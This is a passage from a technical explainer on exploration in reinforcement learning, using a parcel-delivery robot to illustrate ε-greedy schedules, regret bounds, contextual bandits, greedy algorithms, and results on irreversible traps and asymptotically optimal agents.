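The second row is directly relevant to Holtman's claim because it uses the *covering length*, the number of episodes a random agent needs for an even chance of having tried every action in every state. If success depended on covering the environment, the covering length should have been a good predictor, but it was off by a factor of millions. The agents found optimal policies without seeing anything close to the whole environment. So random exploration is useful on these benchmarks for a different reason from the one Holtman gives.

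The evidence is limited because all 155 environments are deterministic with a fixed start, and the effective horizon does not account for generalisation, in which an agent applies what it learned in one state to similar states. Computing the effective horizon requires a full table of the environment, so a designer cannot usually check in advance whether random exploration will work. Seven full-length Atari games were too large for such tables, so Laidlaw and colleagues could only compare GORP with the two neural-network methods on them. GORP beat both methods in two games and at least one of them in three more.

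### How far away is a better policy?

Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, start from the agent's current policy instead. An ε-greedy agent mostly collects data close to where its greedy policy takes it, so they call this kind of exploration myopic. But to give up a poor policy, the agent only has to find a better one, not the best one, and a better one may be close by.

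Their measure is the *myopic exploration gap*. For an environment small enough for tables, take any alternative policy π′. Let c be the smallest number, not below 1, such that the exploring agent reaches every state and action, at every time step, at least 1/c times as often as π′ does and as its own greedy policy does. The gap is

α = max over π′ of (value of π′ − value of the greedy policy) / √c.

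This α is unrelated to the step size above. The number c is a *coverage coefficient*, which compares how often a policy visits something with how often the agent's data include it. If the robot is stuck on A with ε at 0.1, it tries B on one morning in 30, so c is 30 for the policy "always B". B's advantage is 0.2 deliveries, so α is about 0.037.

Dann and colleagues prove that, leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of episodes an agent spends on poor greedy policies is at most proportional to

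H²·d/α².

Here H is the length of an episode, d measures the complexity of the learning problem (at most the number of state-action pairs in a table), and α is the smallest gap among the poor policies. The paper also constructs environments in which the number is at least proportional to S/α², so the dependence on α is unavoidable. For the robot, 1/α² is 750. In the worst case, the better policy differs from the greedy one at every step, and c can be as large as (A/ε)ᴴ.

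One of their examples is a grid in which the agent has 13 steps, just enough to reach a goal. If only the goal gives a reward, then with four moves and ε at 0.1 there are greedy policies for which 1/α² is about 3 × 10²¹. If every third square on the way also has a small reward, a breadcrumb, then any poor policy misses at least one breadcrumb or the goal, and the agent can pick up the missing reward by changing at most three actions. This brings 1/α² down to at most 43 million, and a computer can run that many episodes. If the breadcrumbs lead away from the goal, the agent learns to follow them to the wrong corner, and for that policy 1/α² is again about 3 × 10²¹.

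Like the effective horizon, the gap depends on the rewards, whereas coverage of the whole environment does not. The agent's data need to cover only what some better policy would visit. Laidlaw and colleagues object that the resulting bounds are impractical and often vacuous, meaning too large to rule anything out.

The two papers are also in some tension over *potential-based reward shaping*, which adds rewards for progress without changing the optimal policy. In tabular problems, shaping doesn't change the myopic exploration gap either, and Dann and colleagues attribute its practical success to its interaction with the agent's initial estimates. Laidlaw and colleagues tested 77 shaped versions of their gridworlds and report that the effective horizon captures how shaping changes learning times.

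### Events too rare for a falling ε

In the cases so far, the guarantee holds but takes a long time. It can fail if ε falls with time and some of the environment's dynamics appear only rarely. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that may face any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. They point out that an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t may never learn about dynamics that appear only once every 2ᵗ steps.

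For example, suppose door C leads to a large prize on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and nowhere on other days. The robot's chances of exploring on those days are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. These add up to 1, so over an unlimited lifetime the robot explores on only one special day on average, and it then has to pick C out of three doors. The chance that it never opens C on a special day is about 70%. Cohen and colleagues add that if ε falls more slowly, the agent can still miss even rarer events. With a constant ε of 0.1, the robot would eventually open C on a special day, but this would take 30 special days on average, and the thirtieth comes after nearly three million years.

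A schedule based on the time step can fail in an ordinary finite environment too. Suppose an agent on the 20-step chain explores with probability 1/t and its estimates favour going back to the start. To reach the second position, it must explore twice in a row and pick the forward action both times. The chance of doing so from step t is 1/(4t(t + 1)), which sums to one quarter over all t. The agent therefore has at least a 75% chance of never getting past the first position. The schedule c/n(s) avoids this because it depends on the number of visits to each state, so an agent that has rarely been at the first position still explores there at a high rate, however late it is.

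### Changing and partly hidden environments

A record can cover an environment thoroughly and still be out of date. Suppose the robot has explored at a constant rate for ten years, during which A has delivered 60% of the time and B 20%. Then a repair raises B to 80%. The robot keeps trying B, but its average for B includes ten years of old results and will take another 20 years to overtake A's.

The usual remedy is to keep the step size constant, which gives recent results more weight. This breaks the Q-learning theorem's condition on the squares of the step sizes, so the estimates never fully settle. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that permanent exploration keeps an agent adaptable in principle, but that if its step sizes shrink to zero, it keeps exploring without being able to learn from what it finds.

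Hidden variables cause a different problem. Suppose door B works 80% of the time, except on the morning after the robot has opened C, when it never works because C's alarm locks B for a day. The robot sees the same lobby every morning and records only "lobby, door B, failed". If it spends its first year choasing among the three doors at random, B will work on only about 53% of its trials, since one trial in three follows a visit to C. A works on 60%, so the robot will conclude that A is better, although it would deliver 80% of its parcels by always taking B. More random data would only bring its estimate for B closer to 53%. The robot would have to include the previous day's door in its description of the state, and it won't learn this from random exploration unless its learning method looks for such patterns.

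### Environments that respond to the policy

In all these cases, the result of an action depends on what has happened. In some environments, it also depends on what the agent was likely to do. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study learning agents in such environments in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. The name comes from Newcomb's problem, a decision theory puzzle in which someone predicts which boxes a player will choose and uses that prediction to decide what to put in them.

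Suppose a thief knows the robot's policy but not its random draws, and each morning waits behind door A or door B with the same probabilities as the robot chooses them. If the robot takes A 95% of the time, A works on 5% of mornings and B on 95%. An ε-greedy robot that prefers A will eventually notice that B does better and switch, and the thief will switch too. The robot can't settle on either door, because its estimate for that door would sink to 5% while its estimate for the other rose to 95%.

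The only stable policy here is to choose each door half the time. Bell and colleagues call a policy *ratifiable* if it takes only actions that are optimal given that the agent follows that policy. They show that agents that learn action values can converge only to ratifiable policies. A ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, but in some cases a learning agent normally can't converge to it, and so never converges at all. Unless its estimates for the two doors are exactly tied, an ε-greedy robot with ε at 0.1 picks one door with 95% probability, so it can't keep choosing each door half the time.

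The robot's record in this case contains endless trials of both doors, but it has no fixed probability to converge to, because A's chance of working changes whenever the policy does. Exploration is part of the policy, so it also changes the odds. If the designer raised ε from 0.1 to 0.2, the less favoured door would work on 90% of mornings instead of 95%.

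## How much exploration is enough, and when is none needed?

An agent can learn its whole environment and still lose a lot of reward while doing so. Researchers compare exploration methods by how fast regret grows with the number of steps, T. If the only doors are A and B, which work 60% and 80% of the time, the robot loses an expected 0.2 deliveries each morning it takes A.

With ε fixed at 0.1, the robot takes A on 5% of mornings even after it has learned that B is better, so it loses 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 deliveries a day for as long as it runs. A greedy robot that tries each door once gets stuck on A at least 12% of the time, so on average it loses at least 0.12 × 0.2 = 0.024 deliveries a day. For both robots, regret grows in proportion to T. The risks differ, though. Every ε-greedy robot loses about four deliveries a year, while most greedy robots end up losing nothing and those stuck on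 A lose 73 a year.

### Explore first, then commit

One way to stop paying is to explore for a while and then stop. The robot tries each door m times and from then on takes the one with the better average. If Δ is the gap between the doors, the trials of the worse door cost m·Δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far averages stray from their true values, the worse door comes out ahead with probability at most exp(−m·Δ²). Expected regret is therefore at most

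m·Δ + T·Δ·exp(−m·Δ²).

A designer who knows Δ can set m to about ln(T·Δ²)/Δ². This reduces the second term to 1/Δ, and regret grows with the logarithm of T.

A designer who doesn't know Δ has to allow for every possible gap. The second term is small when the gap is tiny, because choosing the wrong door hardly matters, and when the gap is large, because the robot will almost never choose wrongly. It is largest at Δ = 1/√(2m), where it is about 0.43·T/√m. The first term is at most m, since no gap is larger than 1. The sum of these two maximums is smallest when m is about 0.36·T^(2/3), and regret is then at most about 1.1·T^(2/3). A robot with a thousand mornings should therefore try each door 36 times.

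This calculation requires knowing T in advance. Setting ε to t^(−1/3) on morning t gives the same T^(2/3) growth without knowing T. The robot then explores with probability 10% on morning 1,000 and 1% on morning 1,000,000.

### Letting ε fall as 1/t

Regret can grow more slowly if ε falls faster, but the right speed depends on the gap. Suppose ε is a/t for some constant a. By morning t, the robot has made about (a/2)·ln t random trials of each door. Putting this number into Hoeffding's inequality gives a chance of ranking the doors wrongly of about

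t^(−a·Δ²/2).

The loss from random trials is proportional to 1/t each morning, so its total grows logarithmically. The total loss from wrong rankings grows no faster if their probability also falls at least as fast as 1/t, which requires a ≥ 2/Δ². For doors A and B, 2/Δ² is 50.

In *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (2002), Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer proved that regret is logarithmic if the designer knows a lower limit on the smallest gap and sets *a* accordingly. They use a larger *a* than the rough calculation does. For our robot it is just over 250, so the robot would act entirely at random for the first 250 mornings.

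If a is too small for the gap, regret grows as a power of T. The schedule 0.9/t meets the conditions of the convergence theorem for Q-learning, but by the rough calculation its chance of a wrong ranking falls only as t^(−0.018). After a million mornings, that factor would still be 0.78.

### The Lai–Robbins bound

In 1985 Lai and Robbins proved that no method can beat logarithmic regret in an ordinary bandit problem, as long as the method has to work for all possible success rates. Suppose the robot has correctly settled on B. It cannot be sure that A is worse, because in another building A might deliver slightly more than 80% of parcels and merely have had a bad run. The probability that such a door looks like a 60% door over n trials is roughly exp(−n·D), where

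D = 0.6·ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4·ln(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.105.

D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how quickly trials distinguish a 60% door from an 80% door. In the other building, a robot that gave up on A would have regret proportional to T. To keep that risk small, the probability must be no more than about 1/T, so n must be at least ln(T)/D. The robot must therefore take A about 66 times in the first thousand mornings, losing 13 deliveries, and 132 times in the first million, losing 26.

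The bound applies to the long run. A method can do slightly better over a short period or if someone tuned it to these particular doors.

### Methods that adjust to the gap themselves

Upper-confidence methods, which apply optimism in the face of uncertainty, get logarithmic regret without knowing the gap. The version that Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer analysed takes the action with the highest value of

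average reward + √(2·ln t / n),

where n is the number of times the agent has tried that action. Each trial of A shrinks A's bonus. Once the robot knows B well, it stops taking A when A's bonus falls below 0.2, which happens after about 50·ln t trials. As ln t creeps up, the bonus grows back and the robot tries A again. If the gap were 0.1 instead, the robot would make about four times as many trials of A without anyone changing a setting. An ε-greedy schedule can't do this because it fixes the number of random trials in advance.

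Thompson sampling adjusts in a similar way. The chance that A's random draw exceeds B's shrinks as evidence against A builds up, and shrinks faster when the gap is wide. Kaufmann, Korda and Munos proved in 2012 that for rewards of 0 or 1, Thompson sampling matches the Lai–Robbins bound in the long run.

The table gives approximate regret in deliveries for doors A and B. The figures for fixed and falling ε leave out the mistakes the robot makes while its estimates are still poor.

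| Method | 1,000 mornings | 1,000,000 mornings |
|---|---|---|
| greedy after one trial of each door | at least 24 | at least 24,000 |
| ε fixed at 0.1 | 10 | 10,000 |
| ε = 250/t, random for the first 250 mornings | 60 | 230 |
| explore, then commit, gap unknown | 13 | 720 |
| explore, then commit, best m for these doors | 12 | 40 |
| upper-confidence method | 26 | 130 |
| Lai–Robbins bound | 13 | 26 |

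Over a thousand mornings, or nearly three years, the simple fixed ε does as well as any alternative. The rates begin to matter over much longer periods, or for a website that makes a million choices a day.

### Where added noise is as good as anything

For some problems, no clever exploration can improve on the growth rate that simple random noise achieves. Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, prove this for the *linear quadratic regulator*, a standard model in control engineering. The state x is a list of numbers, such as a drone's position and speed, and the controller chooses a list of inputs u, such as motor thrusts. The next state is

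x′ = F·x + G·u + noise,

where F and G are fixed matrices that the learner doesn't know. The cost of each step is a known quadratic function of x and u, and the best controller has the form u = K·x.

The learner uses certainty equivalence with dither, estimating F and G by least squares. It updates its estimates at the start of each new stretch of time, and each stretch is twice as long as the one before. In a stretch of τ steps, the added noise has variance √(d_x/τ), where d_x is the number of state variables. With d_u inputs, regret is of the order of

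√(d_u²·d_x·T),

leaving out logarithmic factors. Simchowitz and Foster also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate, which settled a conjecture that logarithmic regret was possible.

Noise does better here than at the doors because the loss is flat near its minimum, so errors in the estimates add a loss per step proportional to the squared error. Ignoring the dimensions, noise of variance σ² adds about σ²·τ to the loss over a stretch of τ steps. The squared error is about 1/(σ²·τ), so the errors add about 1/σ² over the stretch. The sum is smallest at σ² = 1/√τ, where each term is about √τ. In the worst case at the doors, the loss per step is proportional to the error itself, and the same calculation gives a total loss of about T^(2/3).

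A system with one state variable and one input shows why some added noise is necessary. Suppose F and G are both 1 and each step costs x² + u². The best controller is u = −0.62·x, and apart from noise, it shrinks the state to 38% of its size at each step. The same controller would produce the same behaviour if F were 0.69 and G were 0.5, although the best controller for that system is u = −0.38·x. A learner that follows its controller perfectly can't tell the two systems apart, because its input is always −0.62 times the state.

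The result requires the learner to start with a controller that already keeps the system stable and to see the full state. The main proof assumes Gaussian noise in the system, and the constants grow steeply for systems that are hard to control. Simchowitz and Foster point out that ε-greedy has severe drawbacks in general reinforcement learning.

### Varied situations can replace exploration

In a *contextual bandit*, the agent sees a description of the situation, called the context, before each choice. For example, a doctor sees a patient's records before choosing a drug. The agent's actions don't affect which contexts arrive, so the contexts can provide variety that the agent would otherwise have to create.

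Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi wrote *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (2017) partly because of medicine, where giving a patient a treatment that looks worse may be unethical. In their model, an action's expected reward is a weighted sum of the context's features, and each action has its own unknown weights. They prove that a greedy algorithm has logarithmic regret, the best possible rate, if there are two actions and the contexts are diverse enough. Contexts are diverse enough if, however one cuts their space in half through zero, those in each half still vary in every direction.

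Suppose the robot's parcels differ in weight and size, both measured relative to the average. If the robot rates door A higher for one parcel, it rates door B higher for a parcel with the opposite features, because reversing the sign of every feature reverses the sign of both sums. So whatever the robot's estimates are, each door looks best for some parcels. As long as both kinds of parcel keep arriving, the robot keeps using both doors and its estimates keep improving.

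This symmetry requirement also limits the theorem, because it rules out a constant term in the reward, such as a door that works 20 percentage points better for every parcel, which is how B differs from A in our example. The theorem may also fail to apply when there is a third action, because one of the actions may never look best. Bastani and colleagues show that the greedy algorithm can still succeed in these cases with some probability, which is higher with less noise, fewer actions, or more initial data.

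*A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit Problem* (Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) assumes far less natural variety. An adversary picks the contexts, and each then receives a little Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If one formula governs all actions, as when a lender scores every applicant in the same way, the greedy algorithm needs no starting data. With d features, its regret is at most of order √(T·d)/σ², ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving σ quadruples the bound.

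If each action has its own formula, as with different drugs, the algorithm needs some initial observations of every action. Without enough, regret can grow in proportion to T with constant probability. The number required doesn't depend on T. Kannan and colleagues call it small, while *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) calls it substantial. Both descriptions are fair because the number grows as the noise shrinks. Someone has to collect these observations, so for separate formulas the result reduces exploration to a fixed amount at the start.

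### Very many actions

A greedy algorithm can also do well when there are so many good actions that losing some of them doesn't matter. Suppose the building has a thousand doors with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the robot has tried each once. It picks a door that worked and uses it until it fails. That door's average is then below 1, so the robot switches to a door that has never failed. Once every door has failed at least once, the door with the longest run of successes before failing has the highest average, and it is probably a very good one. The robot will have abandoned some excellent doors after one early failure, but this does little harm because it needs only one good door.

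*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) cites earlier work in which the greedy algorithm's regret grows more slowly than T in settings like this one. One such setting has far more than √T actions, with uniformly distributed average rewards.

### A comparison on more than 500 datasets

Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018), in *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, tested how often exploration pays in practice. They took 533 datasets, nearly all of them for classification, and turned each into a contextual bandit. The algorithm sees an example, picks a label as its action, and learns only whether that label was right. They compared the greedy algorithm with four exploring ones:

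- RegCB, an upper-confidence method;
- Cover-NU, which maintains a varied set of good policies and randomises among them;
- bagging, which approximates Thompson sampling by training several policies on resampled data;
- ε-greedy.

The table shows the number of datasets on which the greedy algorithm was significantly better minus the number on which it was significantly worse. "Fixed" means that all settings except the learning rate were the same across 330 datasets, and "tuned" means that the best settings were used for each of 530 datasets. The loss was either −1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one, or 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one.

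| Greedy compared with | Fixed, −1/0 | Fixed, 0/1 | Tuned, −1/0 | Tuned, 0/1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegCB | −7 | −64 | −30 | −124 |
| Cover-NU | +10 | −17 | −93 | −150 |
| bagging | +50 | +36 | −22 | −75 |
| ε-greedy | +54 | +52 | +58 | +5 |

The greedy algorithm beat ε-greedy in all four comparisons, though only barely in the last. How it compares with the other methods depends heavily on the set-up. Tuning favours methods with many settings because they get more attempts at each dataset, and the greedy algorithm has few settings. The first two columns are therefore more relevant to a designer who can't try out settings beforehand. But even in those columns, changing the numbers that stand for right and wrong turned the greedy algorithm's near-tie with RegCB into a clear loss.

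These datasets suit a greedy algorithm. Of the 525 ordinary classification datasets, 404 have only two labels, the case covered by Bastani and colleagues' theorem. Bietti and colleagues also shuffled the examples, so nothing changed over time. They conclude that uniform random exploration hurts performance in most cases but may be necessary on the hardest datasets. However, the log from ε-greedy, which explores this way, gave much better estimates of other policies' performance than the logs from the greedy algorithm, RegCB or Cover-NU.

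### A test for when greed succeeds

These results cover separate cases, whereas Slivkins and colleagues give a single condition for every problem in which the learner knows a finite list of possible reward functions that includes the true one. At each step, their greedy algorithm picks the function on the list that best fits the data and takes the best action under that function.

A function on the list is a *decoy* if it ranks an inferior action highest and correctly predicts that action's average reward. A greedy algorithm that relies on the decoy takes the inferior action and gets rewards that match the prediction, so it has no reason to switch. If the list contains no decoy, the greedy algorithm's regret grows at most logarithmically with T, whatever data it starts with. If there is a decoy and the algorithm starts with a single trial of each action, it has a positive probability of taking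 the inferior action forever, so its expected regret grows in proportion to T.

If the robot knows that the success rates of A and B add up to 140%, it can learn that A works 60% of the time by repeatedly taking A, then deduce that B works 80% of the time. There is no decoy, and the greedy robot succeeds. If it knows nothing about how the doors are related, a building in which A works 60% of the time and B 40% is a decoy, because A is the best door there and performs exactly as it does in the real building.

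Knowing how the actions are related is often not enough to make exploration unnecessary. Suppose the robot chooses a speed, fast or slow, and a route, left or right, and knows that their effects on delivery time add up. Going fast saves 4 minutes and going slow loses 4, while the left route saves 2 and the right route loses 2. The best choice is fast and left, which saves 6 minutes. Fast and right saves only 2 minutes, but it is a decoy. The robot would see the same result if going fast and taking the right route each saved 1 minute and the alternatives each lost 1, and then fast and right would be the best choice. Slivkins and colleagues show that almost all problems of this linear kind contain decoys. The same is true when the learner knows only that similar actions have similar rewards.

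In contextual bandits, whether exploration is needed depends on what the learner knows about how rewards are structured. With linear rewards and varied enough contexts, the learner can work out all the weights from the results of any policy, so no decoy can exist. If the learner knows only that similar contexts and actions give similar rewards, decoys are common, however varied the contexts are.

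Slivkins and colleagues attribute the greedy algorithm's successes mostly to the problem being easy. Without decoys, any algorithm succeeds if it stops taking an action once it has established the action's value and found it inferior. With decoys, failures may still be rare, since the proof guarantees only that they occur with some probability, which can be extremely small. For the plain two-door problem, the 12% calculated earlier is far more informative than this guarantee. Slivkins and colleagues also extend the decoy condition to reinforcement learning in episodes with a finite list of possible environments, so it applies to an agent that plans with its best-fitting model and never explores.

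Checking for decoys requires a list of possible reward functions, which a designer may not have. Bastani and colleagues propose an algorithm called Greedy-First that monitors its data instead. It starts out greedy. After a set number of steps, it begins to check how much the contexts recorded for each action vary in the direction where they vary least. If this variation falls below a threshold for any action, the algorithm switches permanently to a method with forced exploration. The threshold rises in proportion to time. Greedy-First's regret is logarithmic even without diverse contexts and with more than two actions. When there are two actions and the contexts are diverse, it most likely never switches. But if one action is worse in every context, as A is in our example, Greedy-First always ends up exploring, because a good algorithm takes that action less and less often, and the variation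 in its recorded contexts falls below the threshold.

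## What happens when an exploratory action cannot be undone?

The guarantees for random exploration in finite environments held only with door D bricked up. With D open, a single random choice can put the robot in the stairwell permanently. Once the robot has made a delivery through A or B, its greedy choice is never D. But with ε fixed at 0.1 and four doors to draw from, it still takes D with probability 0.025 each day. Its chance of surviving the next 100 days is 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 8%, and it takes an average of 40 days to fall.

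A falling ε helps for a while. If ε is 1/t, the robot takes D on day t with probability 1/(4t), and its chance of surviving n days shrinks roughly as n^(−1/4). That is slow, but the limit is zero, so the robot falls eventually with probability 1. If ε is 1/t², the chance of surviving for ever is

(1 − 1/4) · (1 − 1/16) · (1 − 1/36) · … = 2/π,

or about 64%. Most of the risk comes on day 1, when the robot acts entirely at random.

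| ε on day t | Survives 100 days | Survives 1,000,000 days | Survives for ever | Random trials of B, if D were bricked up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | practically 0 | 0 | unlimited |
| 1/t | 26% | 2.6% | 0 | unlimited |
| 1/t² | 64% | 64% | 64% | 0.41 on average |

The 1/t² robot is safer only because it hardly explores. Even if D were blocked off and the robot ran forever, it would have a 64% chance of never picking B at random, the same as its chance of never picking D. With D open, only about 28% of such robots both avoid the stairwell and try B at random at least once.

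### The Borel–Cantelli lemmas

Two standard results on endless sequences of chance events, the Borel–Cantelli lemmas, explain why the schedules divide in this way.

- If the probabilities of the events add up to a finite number, then with probability 1 only finitely many of the events happen.
- If the probabilities add up to infinity and the events are independent, then with probability 1 infinitely many of them happen.

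The designer could draw the robot's random numbers for every day in advance. On day t, B and D would each come up with probability ε/4, so the sums of their probabilities over all days are either both finite or both infinite. If the sums are finite, the robot eventually stops trying B at random, possibly without ever having tried it. If they are infinite, B comes up endlessly in the draws, but D also comes up, and the robot's exploration ends the first time it does. The Q-learning theorem requires endless trials of every action, so if the robot explores without regard to danger, any schedule that would provide them also guarantees that it eventually falls.

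Changing the schedule doesn't change how much the robot learns before it falls. A random draw is as likely to pick D as B, so D comes first half the time. On average, the robot makes one random trial of B before it falls, whether ε is fixed at 0.1 or decreases as 1/t. A robot that gave up on B after a single failure needs at least two successes to raise B's average above A's 0.6, and it gets them before it falls only about one time in six.

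A designer could avoid the dilemma by making the probability of D decrease faster than the probability of B, but would have to know which door is D. Softmax does part of this automatically, since it favours doors with high estimates. With β at 10 and estimates of 0.6, 0.8, 0 and 0, the robot lasts about nine years on average. It still eventually falls with probability 1, because its chance of taking D stops decreasing.

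### Asymptotic optimality

The calculations so far cover one building and one kind of randomness. A general result requires a standard of success that applies to any agent in any environment. Theorists commonly use *asymptotic optimality*, which means that the agent eventually acts as well as possible given the situation it is in by then.

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines a strong and a weak form of asymptotic optimality. Let V be the expected future reward under the agent's policy, discounted and scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let V* be the highest value any policy could achieve from the same point. An agent is *strongly* asymptotically optimal if the gap V* − V goes to zero in every environment of the class under study. It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the average of the gap over time goes to zero, so the agent can keep making serious mistakes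 forever as long as they become rare enough.

Both definitions compare the agent with the best policy from its current position. In the stairwell, no policy can deliver anything, so V* and V are both zero and the robot counts as optimal. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) points out that even an agent that destroys itself on the first step can satisfy the strong definition. Lattimore and Hutter knew about this problem and thought it unavoidable for learning algorithms in environments with traps.

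They also constructed a weakly asymptotically optimal agent that explores on the 1/t schedule. At step k it begins a burst of random actions with probability 1/k, and the burst lasts about log k steps. Between bursts it takes the first environment on a list of possible ones that is consistent with everything it has seen, and follows the best plan for that environment. The bursts get longer because some discoveries need many right actions in a row, as in the 20-step chain. Once the bursts are long enough, each has a fixed chance of containing the right sequence. Since the probabilities 1/k add up to infinity, some burst will eventually contain it, and by the same lemma some burst will also take the robot through door D.

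Lattimore and Hutter proved that, for any computable way of discounting, no policy that always responds to the same history with the same action can meet the strong standard in all deterministic computable environments. Such a policy has to stop exploring at length after some point, so it misses a reward that lengthy exploration would earn later. The agent Inq, from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, meets the strong standard if its planning horizon is bounded. It explores at random times, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn.

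### Why an asymptotically optimal agent tries everything

Cohen and colleagues proved that any agent that meets the strong standard in all computable environments eventually behaves, in effect, like the 1/t robot. Their one assumption about the real environment, which they call *No Heaven*, is that the agent's value never approaches 1, so the agent can never expect near-perfect future reward. The robot's building satisfies this assumption because no door delivers more than 80% of parcels.

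The main step is the *Try Everything* lemma, which concerns any recognisable situation that keeps recurring and any course of action that a computer could carry out. With probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will follow that course from that situation for any given number of steps, infinitely often.

To see why, suppose the robot never opens door D. Now consider a second building that is identical except that D leads to a room where every parcel arrives from then on. The robot would have the same record in both buildings, so it would never open D in the second one either. It would always earn at most 0.8 there when it could earn 1. The second building is also a computable environment, so the robot would fail the standard.

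If the agent opened a different door a hundred times, found it useless and gave up, the proof would use a building in which the 101st opening brings perfect reward for ever. There is such a building for every number, so the agent can never stop for good. (The No Heaven assumption guarantees that a gap remains. An agent that already had near-perfect reward would lose almost nothing by not looking further.)

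The theorem follows quickly. Call an event *accessible* if some recurring situation gives the agent a recognisable opportunity to bring it about with at least some fixed positive probability. If an event always stays accessible, the agent takes that opportunity again and again, and the probability that the event has not yet happened goes to zero. For example, if a hatch closes behind the robot once in a thousand uses on average, the probability that it has not closed is 37% after a thousand uses and 0.005% after ten thousand. So, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

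Cohen and colleagues apply this to the event "the agent gets destroyed" and conclude that either the agent is destroyed, or a time comes after which it has no recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. They call the second outcome *incapacitation*. They reason that almost anything with real abilities could use them to destroy itself, just as a mental hospital has to treat a pen as a hazard. They make an exception for chess programs, which never had the ability to destroy themselves.

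They deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined because the theorem holds for every event. For a sceptical reader, they suggest defining it as the set of all histories for which that reader, if asked whether the agent seems to have been destroyed, would say yes with more than 90% probability.

"Incapacitated" is the weaker half of the theorem's conclusion. If the building's manager bricks up door D, the robot can no longer fall through it, but it has lost nothing it needs. The theorem therefore allows a narrow machine in a well-designed building to work usefully for a long time. It is more worrying for an agent with wide abilities, which would have to lose every means of destroying itself.

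For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, a slightly weaker theorem holds. The event either happens or stops being *regularly* accessible, meaning that the opportunities no longer make up a positive fraction of the agent's time. If door D were unlocked only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, a robot with ordinary discounting could ignore it for ever, because those days have no effect on the long-run average.

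The proof doesn't rely on uniform random actions, so it also applies to directed exploration. Besides Inq, Cohen and colleagues discuss two weakly optimal agents. The first applies Thompson sampling to whole environments instead of single actions. It repeatedly draws an environment and acts optimally for it over some period. The second, BayesExp, explores whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, which falls over time. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) states that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely costly or dangerous.

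Cohen and colleagues also ran approximate versions of these three agents on a 10 × 10 grid in which each square had a 20% chance of being an inescapable trap with a reward of −30 at every step. On average over 20 runs, all three did worse than the study's mentor, which used the traps' locations to avoid them and otherwise moved at random. The three agents explored until they fell into the traps. The test was small and the environment was designed to be dangerous, but the result shows that such agents can become trapped in finite time, not only in the limit.

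An ε-greedy agent generally falls outside the theorem, since it is not asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. The Borel–Cantelli argument covers it instead.

### Why theory often assumes that mistakes can be undone

Most theoretical work on reinforcement learning avoids this problem by assuming an *ergodic* environment, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Many training environments are like this. On the cliff grid, a fall only sends the agent back to the start, and a video game restarts after the player dies.

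The assumption is popular because strong guarantees are impossible without it. Suppose the robot knows that A delivers 60% of parcels and B delivers 80%, and that it is in one of two buildings. D is the stairwell in the first building but delivers every parcel in the second. A robot that takes D loses 0.8 deliveries a day forever in the first building, and a robot that never takes D loses 0.2 a day forever in the second. If the robot takes D with probability p on the first morning and otherwise never, its expected daily losses are 0.8p in the first building and 0.2(1 − p) in the second. Setting p to 0.2 minimises the larger of these losses, and the robot then loses 0.16 deliveries a day in either building. No learning algorithm can make regret grow more slowly than linearly with time in both buildings, because the robot can tell them apart only by taking D, which ends its deliveries permanently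 if it is in the first.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) shows that regret can grow more slowly than time without full ergodicity, provided that the environment is *recoverable* and the discounting meets some requirements. An environment is recoverable if an agent that follows the worst possible policy until some late time, then switches to the best one, can still get nearly all the value it would have had by acting optimally throughout.

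Whether an environment is recoverable depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose the stairwell has a hidden exit that always takes a month to find. If the robot's horizon stays the same, a lost month matters as much in its tenth year as in its first, and the environment is not recoverable. If the robot plans further ahead as it ages, the month shrinks relative to its horizon, and the environment is recoverable. If the stairwell has no exit, the environment is not recoverable under any horizon.

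Engineers often make simplifying assumptions that are false. Cohen and colleagues compare two of them, ergodicity and Gaussian noise. An algorithm designed for Gaussian noise usually does only a little worse on real noise, but one designed for an ergodic environment may fail catastrophically in an environment with traps, because its designer assumed that catastrophe was impossible. They note that agents designed for low regret in ergodic environments were already known to fall into traps. Their result goes further because it concerns asymptotic optimality, a much weaker standard that requires the agent only to make the best of wherever it has ended up.

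The assumption can sometimes be made true. Cohen and colleagues give the example of parents, who try to arrange a small child's surroundings so that the child may break an arm but not a neck.

### Bayesian agents may stop exploring

An agent does not have to explore forever. A *Bayes-optimal* agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each environment it considers possible. It updates these probabilities as it learns and chooses the policy with the highest expected reward. It explores only when it expects to gain more reward from the information than it loses by exploring.

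Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. The safe action always pays 0.5. The risky one pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent gives a probability of one half to the change never coming. It gives a probability of

1 / (2(i + 1)(i + 2))

to the change coming at step i, which makes 1/4 for step 0. Its discount factor is 0.9, and values are scaled so that 0.5 at every step is worth 0.5.

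At step 0, always taking the safe action is worth 0.5. Trying the risky action once, and keeping to it if it pays, is worth

0.25 · 1 + 0.75 · 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.5875.

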